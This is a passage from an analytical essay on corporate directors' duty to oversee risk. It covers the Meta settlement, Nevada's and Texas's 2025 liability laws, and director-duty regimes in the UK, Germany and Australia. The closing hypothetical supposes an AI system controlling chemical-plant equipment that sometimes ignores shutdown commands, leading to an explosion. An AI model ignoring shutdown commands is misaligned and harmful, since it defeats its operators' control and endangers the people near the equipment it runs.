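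The settlement amount stayed secret until November. Insurers would pay Meta $190 million, which Insurance Journal (2025) described as about 3 percent of the $7 billion or more that the shareholders wanted. The shareholders' lawyers planned to ask for up to 30 percent of the settlement, plus $4.8 million in expenses. If the court granted the full request, Meta would keep about $128 million. The defendants admitted no wrongdoing. The court approved the settlement in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026).

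Meta also agreed to change some of its policies. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency of the Action, Proposed Settlement of the Action* (2025), whose account of the case came from the parties' lawyers, lists four changes:

- Meta's whistleblower program will explicitly cover suspected privacy violations, and a board committee will receive a summary of identified privacy issues every quarter.
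- Directors get their own code of conduct.
- Zuckerberg no longer has authority to decide on directors' potential conflicts of interest.
- The chief legal officer, or a designee, must approve executives' prearranged plans for selling stock, and executives can change a plan or end it early only once a year.

Of the four changes, only the quarterly summary clearly improves what the board hears about privacy. It resembles what Boeing accepted for airplane safety. The third change may matter more at a company whose founder has so much power, but it addresses conflicts of interest, not oversight.

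### Why each side claims the case

In *$190M Settlement Secured in Case Against Meta*, Scott+Scott, one of the shareholders' law firms, says the settlement sent a message that even the most powerful directors must take oversight seriously. Meta said it was pleased with a settlement that "reinforces our longstanding commitment to strong corporate governance." Neither statement is worth much as evidence, because the firm was seeking a fee and Meta's directors avoided testifying.

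Discovery gives supporters of the wider duty a better argument, because some of the richest people in the world had to answer questions under oath about what they knew. If Shapira is right that directors dread this, the suit had already done much to deter them before the trial began. But the public heard only a day of testimony, so the embarrassment he relies on was much smaller than it would have been after another week.

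Skeptics can point out that the shareholders settled for a small fraction of what they had sought, even though the facts were so favorable to them. The shareholders had a binding federal order, a $5 billion payment over its alleged violation, and nine million pages of documents. As of July 2025, no shareholder had ever won on a claim of a total lack of oversight, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Deal Cuts Short Landmark Test of Corporate Oversight Law* (2025). Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, told Bloomberg Law that McCormick would not have needed strained reasoning to rule for Zuckerberg.

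Jill Fisch of the University of Pennsylvania expected the settlement amount to reflect what the parties thought they could prove, because they had already done all the work of the case. If so, 3 percent suggests a weak case. But a settlement that insurers fund also depends on how much insurance there is, and few defendants other than Zuckerberg could have added billions to it, so the figure alone can't show whether the case was weak or the available money was limited.

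It is also somewhat unclear what kind of case the Meta suit was, because it combined several theories. In October 2026 Robert Rhee proposed on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that corporate bad faith takes four distinct forms: intentional misconduct, knowing violation of the law, failure of oversight, and waste of the company's assets. A director who knows that the company is violating a federal order and lets it continue has broken the rule from the Massey case, and a court can hold that director liable without widening the oversight duty. The claim about overpaying the FTC concerned favoring Zuckerberg, and the insider trading claim concerned his own stock sales. The $190 million settlement covered all the claims together, so nobody can say how much of it was for poor oversight.

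Meta is weaker evidence about the change in 2019 than either side suggests, because the suit might well have survived under the older law. Slights ordered the company to produce the first records shortly before the Supreme Court decided *Marchand*, and he relied on the federal order.

### What anyone has measured

The best figures are on court outcomes. By the defense lawyers' count and McCormick's, roughly one in five oversight suits has survived a motion to dismiss since *Marchand*. That rate is still low, and neither count compares it with the years before 2019. Shiman's study covers every Delaware oversight case, so it is stronger evidence of how rarely directors lose. It is weaker evidence that the duty has reshaped boardroom practice, because court decisions mostly describe boards that were sued.

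A much larger study bears on a different complaint, that wider duties mainly enrich lawyers who sue after every scandal. Cox, Thomas and Bai (2025), in *Shareholder Litigation in Delaware*, examined 2,958 separate fiduciary suits from 2004 to 2019. A small group of lawyers and firms filed about half of the complaints, but other lawyers earned the large fees, which suggests that filing many suits and winning big ones are separate lines of work. However, the data cover all kinds of fiduciary suits and end in the year of *Marchand*, so they provide only a baseline for studying what came afterward.

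Evidence about boards themselves is much thinner:

| Possible effect | Evidence | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| More suits survive dismissal | About one in five since 2019 | A real count, but with no matching figure for earlier years |
| Larger settlements | $237.5 million at Boeing and $190 million at Meta | Court records, but only two cases, and insurers paid both |
| New committees and directors | Boeing's safety committee; new independent directors at Meta | Both companies were also under heavy pressure from regulators and the public |
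| Fuller minutes | Law firms' advice to clients | An impression, from firms that sell the advice |

PPC Land reports that Meta acknowledged in the settlement that the suit was "a significant factor" in its appointment of several independent directors. The acknowledgment is weak evidence of the suit's effect, because it helped the plaintiffs' lawyers justify their fee and Meta lost nothing by making it. Boeing formed its safety committee in 2019, the year of the second crash, and would have needed one then whatever Delaware law required.

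Researchers would have trouble isolating the effect by studying share prices. They could check whether Delaware companies gained or lost value on the day of the *Marchand* decision, compared with similar companies incorporated elsewhere. But investors may not have recognized the decision's importance that day, and a small change in a small risk of liability would be hard to distinguish from ordinary market movements. Even a clear result would show only how investors expected the decision to affect profits, not whether the companies' products became safer.

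### Conduct or paperwork

Both sides can accept nearly all of these facts, but they disagree about what directors do with the reports they now receive. Supporters think a director who reads about privacy violations every quarter will eventually ask why they keep happening. Critics expect the director to accept the reports without pressing management, even if the minutes record a thoughtful discussion.

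The door plug case gives the critics some support, because Boeing's board had a safety committee and regular reports by 2024 and a plane still left the factory without four bolts. One failure doesn't prove them right, since nobody can count the accidents that the reports prevented. Comparing how often companies break the law would be more useful. Federal inspectors apply the same food, drug and mine safety rules to companies incorporated in Delaware and elsewhere, so a faster fall in violations at the Delaware companies after 2019 would be good evidence that the duty changes conduct. The comparison would be imperfect, because boards of companies incorporated elsewhere often follow Delaware law too.

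The law gives directors a stronger incentive to obtain reports than to act on them. A board that receives no reports on a central legal risk risks liability under the first branch. Once it receives reports, Zurn's 2026 ruling leaves directors fairly safe unless a report clearly shows lawbreaking or something close to it. Whether they act on the other reports is mostly up to them.

### Could regulators do it better?

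The FTC got 26 times as much money from Meta as the shareholders did, and it also obtained an order that restricts Meta's business for twenty years. States can demand even more. In October 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal story listed on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Meta was told it must pay New Mexico $25 billion in a data-privacy case. Regulators can also write rules for a whole industry and inspect companies before anyone is hurt, whereas shareholders can sue only after the company has lost money. Much of the strength of the shareholders' suit against Meta came from the FTC, whose 2012 order imposed the legal obligation that the directors had allegedly ignored.

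Supporters of the duty can answer that the same order was already in force when Cambridge Analytica got the data. A regulator sees what the company shows it, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX, while directors can demand any document, and the duty gives them a reason to do so. That is a good argument for having both the duty and regulation, but it makes the duty a supplement to regulation that is weakest where no regulator has written a rule.

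The harder disagreement is over who pays. A $5 billion penalty comes out of the company, so shareholders who had nothing to do with the violation bear it. An oversight suit at least names the people who were in charge, which many supporters see as its purpose. In practice, insurers paid in both the Meta and Boeing cases, and Blue Bell's former chief executive had paid a criminal fine before the shareholders' suit reached trial.

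## Moving incorporation to Nevada and Texas

A company may incorporate in any state, so it can change the law that governs its directors without moving offices or employees. Its board and shareholders must both approve the move, and the shareholder vote is much easier to win if the company has a controlling shareholder. *Is “DExit” real?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) advises boards to consider taxes, planned transactions, litigation and who owns the shares before they propose a move.

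Nevada and Texas compete with Delaware partly by giving directors more protection from lawsuits. The sponsor of Texas's 2025 law, quoted in the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* (2025), wanted to shield directors from frivolous suits and make Texas "the corporate law capital of America."

### Nevada's test for personal liability

Nevada's *NRS 78.138*, as of late May 2025, presumes that directors and officers make business decisions in good faith, on an informed basis and for the company's benefit. Anyone seeking damages from them must rebut that presumption and prove a breach of duty that involved "intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law." This protection applies automatically unless the company's articles provide for greater liability, whereas Delaware's exculpation clauses are optional and protect officers less.

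Nevada amended its corporate statutes on May 30, 2025, through AB 239. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *In Nevada, Controlling Shareholders Are Off the Hook*, the state extended its protection from damages to controlling shareholders, which no state had done before.

An oversight claim could meet Nevada's test, but it would be difficult. *We now know that knowing requires knowledge* explains that in *Chur* (2020), the Nevada Supreme Court held that gross negligence is not enough. The plaintiff has to show that the director knew the conduct was wrongful. In March 2025, a federal judge applied the statute to the chief executive of Airborne Wireless Network. The judge wrote that a jury might find the executive unreasonable or careless, but that this would not be enough to make him liable (Allen Matkins, *Unreasonableness Or Carelessness Is Insufficient To Prove Liability In Nevada*).

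As written, Nevada's standard is close to *Stone v. Ritter*, which also requires directors to have known that they were not doing their job. A director who knows of a duty to monitor safety and deliberately neglects it has arguably committed intentional misconduct. The larger difference is that a Delaware court can, under *Marchand*, infer bad faith from the lack of any board-level reporting system. Nevada's statute does not list bad faith as a ground for liability, so a plaintiff there would probably need evidence that the directors chose not to know. Bishop writes in *Nevada's Director Liability Standard Defeats Another Derivative Suit* that shareholders find it "exceedingly difficult" to persuade judges that directors face a substantial likelihood of liability, which is how plaintiffs usually establish demand futility.

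A plaintiff could argue that the presumption protects only directors "deciding upon matters of business," and that a board that never considered safety made no such decision. Allen made a similar point about the business judgment rule in *Caremark*. But the rest of Nevada's test covers any "failure to act," so the plaintiff would still have to prove intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law.

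Directors who know the company is breaking the law and let it continue can still be liable, because their conduct fits the words "knowing violation of law." Nevada law therefore weakens the first branch of the oversight duty, which requires boards to have a reporting system, much more than the second.

### What Texas changed in 2025

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 29* (2025) sets a similar liability test for listed companies and others that opt in. It presumes that directors and officers act in good faith, on an informed basis, in the company's interests and "in obedience to the law." A plaintiff must rebut at least one of these presumptions and prove a breach that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. The complaint must describe that misconduct in specific detail.

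Nevada's statute limits damages, but the Texas one bars the whole claim, so a shareholder seeking only a court order making the board monitor safety would apparently have to pass the same test. SB 29 also provides that directors do not breach their duties merely by declining to follow other states' laws or court decisions. A Texas judge may find *Marchand* persuasive, but a board does not breach its duties in Texas just by failing to do what *Marchand* requires.

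The law also makes it harder to start a suit and to gather evidence for one:

- **Ownership.** A listed company can require shareholders to own up to 3 percent of its shares before they bring a derivative suit. Several shareholders can combine their holdings to reach the threshold.
- **Records.** Shareholders can't inspect emails or text messages unless the message itself carries out a corporate action. A listed company can also refuse an inspection that it reasonably determines is connected with a derivative suit that the shareholder has brought or is expected to bring.
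- **Independence.** The company can ask a court to decide early whether the directors reviewing a claim are independent. The court should normally rule within 75 days, and its finding is binding unless new facts emerge.

The limit on inspections blocks the usual first step in a Delaware case. Shareholders can still get documents through discovery if a suit goes forward, but they must first describe the directors' misconduct in detail.

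The early ruling on independence is easier to justify. In a Delaware suit against the board of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, almost three years passed before the court found that the company's special litigation committee was not independent, according to JD Supra's *Delaware Ruling Provides Guidance in Derivative Litigation, Underscores Texas Procedural Differences*. By then the committee had investigated for ten months and written a 332-page report. An earlier ruling would have helped both sides.

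### The same silent board in three states

Suppose a listed company makes driverless trucks. Its managers know that the trucks violate a federal braking rule, but they don't tell the board. For three years the directors never discuss safety, and no committee is responsible for it. A truck then kills six people, and the company pays $400 million. A pension fund with 0.2 percent of the shares wants to sue the directors, but no document shows that any of them chose to remain ignorant.

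| State | Bringing the suit | Showing the directors' fault | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | The fund can inspect the minutes and argue that most directors face likely liability | A judge can infer bad faith from the lack of any reporting system | The suit survives a motion to dismiss and probably settles; the result of a trial would be uncertain |
| Nevada | The fund must show likely liability under the stricter statute | Silence in the minutes suggests neglect, but probably not intentional misconduct | Probable dismissal |
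| Texas | If the company has adopted the 3 percent threshold, the fund needs allies with another 2.8 percent | The fund has the same difficulty as in Nevada and must also give specific details without the directors' emails | Almost certain dismissal |

If the company's lawyer had told the directors about the braking violation and they had kept the trucks on the road, the fund would have a plausible claim under all three liability tests. In Texas, the fund would still have to meet the ownership threshold.

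The Texas and Nevada results are predictions based on the statutes and the few rulings on them. The Texas Business Court's *Opinions* page, which has summaries by court staff, lists dozens of rulings between mid-May and November 19, 2026, and none concerns a board's failure to monitor a risk. Nevada has no separate statewide business court, although its legislature has proposed amending the state constitution to create one.

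A federal court issued the first important ruling on the 3 percent threshold. SB 29 took effect on May 14, 2025, and Southwest Airlines adopted the threshold two days later, according to The Texas Lawbook. Vladimir Gusinsky, who owned 100 of the airline's roughly 491 million shares, sued its directors that July for ending free checked bags. In March 2026 Judge Kinkeade dismissed the suit because Gusinsky owned too little stock, as Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026) reports.

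### Who has moved, and why

A ruling on Elon Musk's pay started the current wave of moves. In early 2024 McCormick voided the $56 billion package that Tesla had given Musk, its chief executive, and Tesla moved from Delaware to Texas that year. The consulting firm Analysis Group tracks moves by larger public companies. Its *DExit Trends* (2026) found that Delaware gained a net four of these companies in 2022 and 2023 but lost a net eleven between the start of 2024 and mid-2025. By July 1, 2026, the firm had counted 33 departures and five arrivals.

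Most of the companies that moved around the 2025 shareholder meeting season had a large or controlling shareholder, according to *The State of US Reincorporations*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Commentators linked the moves to rulings against such shareholders and to the general risk of litigation. There is little sign that companies left Delaware because of *Marchand*. But a company that moves to protect its founder's pay also gets weaker rules on safety oversight.

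Most new companies still choose Delaware. Its share of larger stock market listings by US companies fell to 77 percent in 2025 but rose to 87 percent in the first half of 2026. The AI chip maker Cerebras Systems was among those that chose it. These percentages cover only public companies, but private companies make up the great majority of Delaware corporations and provide about two-thirds of the state's revenue from incorporations, according to *An Update on DExit, from the Corporate Census*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

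### SpaceX and xAI

The rocket company SpaceX also moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, as Fortune (2026) reports. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the company is a Texas corporation and that it acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, on February 2, 2026. SpaceX's directors, who are ultimately responsible for a frontier AI developer, therefore owe their duties under Texas law.

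SpaceX announced in its filing a bylaw that sets the threshold for derivative suits at the full 3 percent. That stake is worth about $37 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation used in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*. It is worth about $53 billion at the $1.77 trillion valuation of the stock offering, according to Deminor's *How SpaceX’s IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders*. Deminor, which earns money from investors' lawsuits, quotes public pension officials who think probably only Musk could meet the requirement. That overstates the problem, because shareholders may pool their stock. But any group would have to include some very large investors, who rarely lead derivative suits.

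Shareholders can normally vote out a careless board, as Allen suggested in *Caremark*. But at SpaceX, Musk holds most of a class of stock that elects a majority of the directors. The bylaws also require shareholders to bring disputes in the Texas Business Court, with arbitration as a fallback, and bar jury trials and class actions. If SpaceX's directors never asked whether Grok could help someone make a weapon, few people outside the company could make them explain why.

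### Conduct from before the move

The law of a company's old state usually still governs what its directors owed before a move. But the new state's law can determine who may sue and where, which may matter more. In April 2026 Vice Chancellor Bonnie David of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed three derivative suits that shareholders had filed just as Tesla left. The suits concerned Musk's alleged insider trading, his purchase of Twitter and his work on AI. Tesla's shareholders had approved a bylaw that sent such suits to Texas, and David wrote that she would not "second-guess" their choice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026).

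In October the Texas Business Court went further in *Guillaume v. Armstrong*, a derivative suit involving Coinbase, which had also moved to Texas. The court held that Texas law determines whether a shareholder may bring a derivative suit for a Texas corporation, even if the claims arise under another state's law. Texas requires shareholders to make a written demand on the company before they sue and has no exception for futility, so they could no longer rely on Delaware's.

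By the same reasoning, the 3 percent threshold could block a claim about events that happened while a company was still incorporated in Delaware. SB 29 applies the threshold based on when the shareholder sues, even if the misconduct happened earlier. A company could suffer a disaster, receive a demand for its records, and move to Texas before anyone had enough evidence to sue. Erickson, a law professor, described this danger in Bloomberg Government's *Musk Move to Shift Tesla Cases to Texas Puts Pressure on Delaware*. Lawrence Hamermesh, also a law professor, replied that judges have wide latitude to prevent such maneuvers, and that Tesla left because Musk was angry about the pay ruling.

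Hamermesh's reassurance is stronger for Delaware judges than for Texas ones. Delaware courts can block a lawful step that is unfair, whereas Texas relies more on its statutes, according to The Texas Lawbook. David also limited her ruling to "the present facts," so the result could differ if a company moves to escape a particular suit. But once the dispute is in Texas, a Delaware judge may have no chance to intervene.

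### Delaware's response

Delaware could lose substantial revenue if companies leave. Taxes and fees from businesses registered there provided 26.6 percent of the state's net revenue in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, according to Justin Fox's Newsday column *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026). Besides restricting access to company records, SB 21 gave directors and controlling shareholders more protection. Sullivan & Cromwell says one aim of the amendments was to stem departures. In December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay package.

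The timing of Zurn's dismissal of the Boeing door plug suit in August 2026 is weak evidence that she meant it as part of the same response. The ruling reassured directors who receive candid safety reports, at a time when other boards were considering whether to leave. But Delaware judges dismissed most oversight suits long before companies began moving, and McCormick let the Regions case proceed in September 2025, when the departures were already well known. Whatever Zurn intended, the ruling may persuade some companies to stay.

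Texas may also become less predictable. In November 2026, voters replaced all three judges on the appeals court that reviews the Business Court's decisions. They also elected a Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, who will choose the Business Court's judges in 2028. Republicans still control the state Senate, so the legislature is unlikely to repeal SB 29 soon. But the new judges could interpret "intentional misconduct" more broadly than companies expected when they moved. Fox argues that Delaware's dependence on incorporation revenue commits it to treating companies well, and that Texas has no such commitment.

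### Nuisance suits and safety suits

Gusinsky's case is a good example of what Texas wanted to prevent. The owner of 100 shares asked a court to review an airline's baggage fees, an ordinary business decision. Even a weak suit costs the company money and takes up directors' time, and shareholders bear most of that cost. A threshold also encourages large investors, who have the most to lose from a pointless suit, to decide which claims are worth bringing.

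But the business judgment rule would very likely have defeated Gusinsky's suit in Delaware too. The 3 percent threshold depends only on how much stock the plaintiff owns, so it applies equally to a suit about baggage and a suit about a board that ignored fatal defects. Few pension funds hold 3 percent of a company as large as Boeing, and the two that sued over the 737 MAX might never have reached court under the Texas rules. Investors with larger stakes often have reasons not to sue, such as their relationship with management or the effect on the share price.

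A narrower law could have stopped most nuisance suits without restricting safety claims, for example by exempting suits alleging that a board had no way of monitoring a legal risk to human life. Regulators and injured people can still sue a Texas company, and a bankruptcy trustee could probably sue its directors without meeting the ownership threshold. But the trustee would have to prove intentional misconduct or something equally serious, and could sue only after the company had failed.

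## Directors' duties in the UK, Germany and Australia

The law in the UK, Germany and Australia protects careless directors less than Delaware law does, while Nevada and Texas protect them more. Delaware requires proof of bad faith in an oversight case, but in all three countries a director can breach the duty of care through ordinary negligence. In practice, directors there still rarely have to pay, because few people have both the right to sue and a reason to do it.

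### The UK's duty of care and the Barings collapse

Under section 172 of the Companies Act 2006, directors must act in the way they honestly believe will promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders. They must consider the long term and the interests of employees, the community and the environment, but these don't override the shareholders' interests. Section 174 adds a duty of reasonable care, skill and diligence. It holds a director to the standard of a reasonably diligent person with the knowledge and experience the job calls for, and to a higher standard if the director has more. According to the government's *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, courts traditionally judged directors' skill only against their own knowledge and experience, so less qualified directors faced a lower standard. Unlike a Delaware company, a UK company can't use its founding documents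 to excuse its directors from liability for negligence.

The best-known English decisions on supervision came from the collapse of Barings, a London merchant bank, in February 1995. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, had lost more than £800 million on unauthorized trades. He also ran the back office that recorded and settled his trades, so he could hide the losses while reporting huge profits from what his managers took to be low-risk trading. The government applied to disqualify former Barings directors, and the judge, Jonathan Parker, banned three of them from running companies for four to six years, although none had joined in the fraud. He held that directors have a continuing duty to know enough about the business to do their jobs, and that a director who delegates a task must still supervise it. The Court of Appeal agreed in 2000.

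One of the three, Ron Baker, was responsible for Leeson's trading but did not understand how it could be so profitable. The English court could ban him for incompetence. A Delaware court would have asked whether he knew he was failing at his job, and a manager who sincerely believed in the profits would probably have won.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a legal register of AI agents, notes that an unfit director in the UK must receive a ban of between two and 15 years. This rule applies mainly after a company has become insolvent, although the government can also seek a ban while a company is still solvent.

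### Why shareholders rarely sue, and ClientEarth's attempt

Under section 170 of the *Companies Act 2006*, directors owe their general duties to the company. A shareholder who wants to enforce them must usually bring a derivative claim, which needs the court's permission to continue. The judge first decides from the written evidence whether there is a good enough case for permission, and only then holds a full hearing. The court must refuse permission if a director trying to promote the company's success would not pursue the claim. UK shareholders also have no equivalent of Delaware's section 220 for obtaining board minutes, so a small shareholder has little evidence to go on. A small shareholder also risks a large bill, because the loser normally pays the winner's legal costs.

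In 2023 ClientEarth, an environmental charity that owned 27 shares in Shell, tried to sue Shell's directors. It argued that they had breached sections 172 and 174 by failing to set adequate emissions targets, make a credible plan for reaching net zero by 2050, or prepare Shell to comply with a Dutch court's order to cut emissions. ClientEarth asked the court to declare that the directors had breached their duties and to order them to adopt a lawful climate strategy. It did not seek damages.

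Justice Trower dismissed the claim at the first stage and again after a hearing. *ClientEarth v Shell plc & Ors* (2023), a summary by Erskine Chambers, the barristers' chambers that acted for Shell, sets out his reasons. ClientEarth relied on a statement by one of its own lawyers about what governments and markets accepted, and offered no expert evidence that Shell's plan was one no reasonable board could adopt. Balancing climate risk against Shell's other concerns was a "classic management decision with which the court is ill-equipped to interfere." The order ClientEarth wanted would have needed constant court supervision. Trower also inferred that ClientEarth was suing to impose its own climate policy, and gave weight to shareholders' strong support for Shell's strategy at recent annual meetings.

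The Shell decision is a serious obstacle to claims that a board has managed a long-term danger badly. Trower J deferred to a balancing exercise by Shell's directors, who had published a strategy and reported on it. The decision is less relevant to a board that has never considered the danger, because that board has carried out no such exercise.

*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026), an article about companies that adopt AI rather than develop it, supports this distinction. It describes decisions about adopting AI as "pretty watertight" against claims that the directors failed to act in the company's interests. A UK board that replaces workers with AI is probably safe from such a claim if its minutes show even cursory thought for employees. But if a director never considered the company's interests, a court can apply an objective test instead of asking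 what the director believed. According to the article, the duty of care in section 174 is an easier basis for a claim against a board that fails to deal with AI. The article also describes a case of likely bad faith, in which the chair of a board's technology committee knows that an audit found problems with an AI system and keeps quiet while the board approves a wider rollout.

### Germany's early-warning system

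A German stock corporation has two boards. The management board runs the company full time, and the supervisory board appoints and monitors it. The rules most like Delaware's oversight duty therefore apply first to executives rather than to outsiders who meet once a month.

Members of a German company's management board have a duty of legality. They must obey the law themselves and organize the company so that its employees obey it too, and the profitability of a violation is no defense. Massey's directors had the same obligation in Delaware. Since 1998, Section 91 of the Stock Corporation Act has also required the management board to set up a monitoring system for the early detection of developments that threaten the company's survival, whether or not they involve a violation of law. Since 2021, listed companies have also needed an appropriate and effective internal control and risk management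 system.

Under section 93 of the German Stock Corporation Act, board members must apply the care of a prudent and conscientious manager. The section includes a business judgment rule much like Delaware's. If the company sues, it must show its loss and the conduct that may have caused it, but the board members must prove that they took proper care. Suppose a manufacturer loses €50 million because warnings about a defect never reached the board. In Delaware, a shareholder could cite board minutes that didn't mention the defect, and the directors could answer that the omission doesn't prove bad faith. In Germany, the board members would have to prove their own diligence, and the same minutes would make that difficult.

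The best-known judgment concerned Siemens, whose employees had for years bribed foreign officials from secret accounts to win contracts. In 2008 the company agreed to pay American and German authorities about $1.6 billion. Most of its former leaders settled with the company, but Heinz-Joachim Neubürger, the chief financial officer until 2006, did not. In December 2013 a Munich regional court ordered him to pay Siemens €15 million. He had heard repeated reports of suspicious payments, and the compliance program was clearly not stopping them. Neubürger argued that he was not responsible for compliance. The court held that the whole management board was responsible for a working system, and that a member whose colleagues refused to fix it should have gone to the supervisory board.

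Boeing's directors fared much better in the door plug case, although they too had heard that a compliance problem was persisting. A German court would probably have asked them to prove that leaving it to management was reasonable. Neubürger, however, settled with Siemens for €2.5 million while his appeal was pending, much less than he had been ordered to pay.

A German supervisory board decides whether to sue members of the management board, and it has less discretion not to sue than a Delaware board does. In 1997 the Federal Court of Justice held that a supervisory board must investigate possible claims and must normally pursue those likely to succeed, unless important interests of the company weigh against suing. Supervisory board members who neglect these duties can owe damages themselves. But they may also have approved the strategy that failed, and a lawsuit would draw attention to their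 own supervision. Shareholders with 1 percent of the capital, or shares with a nominal value of €100,000, can ask a court for permission to sue instead, but they seldom do.

German law also prevents a company's insurance from fully covering its management board, whereas insurers paid the whole bill for the directors of Boeing and Meta. The policy must leave each member to pay at least 10 percent of the loss, up to a cap that can't be lower than one and a half times the member's fixed annual salary. Members can buy their own insurance for that share, which weakens the rule.

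The German duty clearly covers business risk. IKB, a German bank, nearly collapsed in 2007 because of subprime investments like Citigroup's. Chandler had dismissed the Citigroup suit, but in 2009 a Düsseldorf appeals court upheld an order for a special audit of IKB because it saw grounds to suspect that the management board had taken on the risk without adequate information. An audit does not establish liability for damages, but the court was willing to examine how a board had handled a lawful investment.

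### Australia's negligence standard

Section 180 of Australia's Corporations Act requires directors and officers to act with the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position at that company. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), a public regulator, enforces it and can ask a court for a financial penalty and a ban on managing companies. The court can also order compensation. The maximum penalty is 5,000 penalty units, whose value the government adjusts, or three times the benefit from the breach, whichever is greater.

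In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), the directors of Centro, a shopping center group, had approved accounts that classified well over A$1 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Management and the auditors had missed the error. Justice Middleton held that the directors should have noticed it, because they knew about the debts and had to read the accounts with that knowledge. *ASIC and The Star* (Hanrahan, 2026) quotes him as saying that directors have a "core, irreducible requirement" to take all reasonable steps to be able to guide and monitor management. The court declared that the outside directors had breached their duty but imposed no penalty on them. They would almost certainly have won in Delaware, because they had been honest and had relied on professionals.

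ASIC has also used section 180 against directors who expose a company to breaches of other laws. In these "stepping stones" cases, ASIC shows first that the company broke a law, and then that a careful director would have prevented it. The leading example involved Emmanuel and Julie Cassimatis, who owned Storm Financial and sold risky, debt-funded investments to people near retirement. The court held in 2016 that they had breached their duty to Storm by exposing it to violations of financial advice law, even though they were its only shareholders. In Delaware, the same claim would have required proof that they knew Storm was breaking the law.

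### Star Entertainment's casinos

In December 2022 ASIC sued eleven directors and officers of Star Entertainment, a casino operator. Star had kept doing business with Suncity, which brought wealthy gamblers to its casinos, despite reports linking Suncity to crime. Customers had also paid for gambling with China UnionPay cards, and Star had disguised the payments as hotel and entertainment expenses. When Star's bank asked about the cards, Star sent it a misleading email. According to the Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Federal Court Star Entertainment judgment* (2026), no one had previously sued a board under the duty of care for poor oversight of a non-financial risk.

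Justice Michael Lee ruled on March 5, 2026 that Matthias Bekier, the former chief executive, and Paula Martin, the former general counsel and chief risk officer, had breached section 180. Mallesons' *Section 180 in action* explains that ASIC did not have to show that Star itself had broken any law. Bekier relied on Australia's business judgment rule for some of his conduct, but the defence failed because he had testified that he never considered the matter, so he had made no decision for the rule to protect. Allen drew the same distinction in *Caremark* between making a decision and failing to consider a matter.

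Lee also decided how far an officer must go when the chief executive already knows of a danger, a question Delaware courts have left open. Martin reported directly to Star's chairman and had to tell the board, not only Bekier.

The seven outside directors won. Lee accepted that they could rely on management until they knew, or should have known, something that would make a prudent director suspicious. He thought that ASIC had exaggerated some dangers with hindsight and that some of the steps it said the directors should have taken were too drastic. He rejected their argument that the board papers were too long to read in full, and added that AI summaries could help directors but not replace their judgment. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)* (Lee, 2026), he warned against reading the directors' victory as approval of how the board had worked.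 With one limited exception, they had failed to pursue questions with the rigor that a casino's obvious risks required.

This result is surprising under a negligence standard. Star's directors were protected because executives had kept important facts from the board, as had happened at SolarWinds. The Australian duty did cover those executives.

On June 17, Lee ordered Bekier to pay a penalty of A$700,000 and banned him for six years, and ordered Martin to pay A$400,000 and banned her for seven, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified*. ASIC had asked for penalties of A$1.3 million and A$1.1 million, with bans of eight and seven years, according to *ASIC v Bekier* (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues, 2026). Two other executives had admitted breaches in 2025 and accepted penalties of A$180,000 and A$60,000. Bekier and Martin appealed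 on July 14. ASIC did not appeal the ruling in favor of the outside directors.

In late October the Federal Court also ruled on a penalty for Star's casino companies over separate claims under anti-money-laundering law. *Star penalty marks first contested AML/CTF issue* (Neilson, 2026) reports that the court called the breaches "egregious" but was reluctant to go above A$260 million because Star had already paid other penalties and lost the use of its casino licenses.

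### Public and private enforcement

Each country has made a different choice about fault and about who enforces the duty:

| | Delaware | UK | Germany | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of fault | Bad faith | Negligence under section 174; lack of good faith under section 172 | Negligence, and board members must prove their care | Negligence |
| Usual enforcer | A shareholder, on the company's behalf | The company, its liquidator, or the government for bans | The supervisory board | ASIC |
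| Usual sanction | A settlement that insurers fund | Disqualification; sometimes damages | Damages, often reduced by settlement | Penalties and disqualification |
| Business risk | Almost never without a legal violation | Covered, but courts defer to boards that weighed it | Covered, expressly if it threatens the company's survival | Covered if harm to the company was foreseeable |

A public enforcer avoids many of the obstacles that defeat Delaware shareholders. ASIC doesn't need to show that the board is too compromised to sue, and it can compel documents and testimony before it goes to court. It can seek a penalty without calculating the company's loss, provided the breach was serious or materially harmed the company. It can also ban people, and insurance can't cover a ban. Bekier told the court that recruiters thought the case had ended his chances of a senior job anywhere in the world.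 He had an interest in saying so, but he had found only about 20 days of paid consulting in Australia in the four years since he resigned.

The weakness of relying on ASIC is that it has many other responsibilities. According to Mallesons, it had sued the whole board of a large listed company only one other time in more than a decade. If ASIC decides not to act, the duty may go unenforced. Private suits in Delaware are more frequent because any shareholder with a promising case can find a lawyer willing to bring it for a share of the recovery.

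The lower standard of fault also makes less difference than it seems to, because judges in all three countries let directors rely on managers and are reluctant to judge decisions in hindsight. It matters most for people who were honest but badly informed, such as Baker and the Centro directors.

### A board that ignored an unregulated danger

Suppose a company sells an AI system that controls equipment in chemical plants. Its executives learn that the system sometimes ignores shutdown commands. No law covers the defect, and the outside directors never ask about safety. A plant explodes, and the company loses most of its customers.

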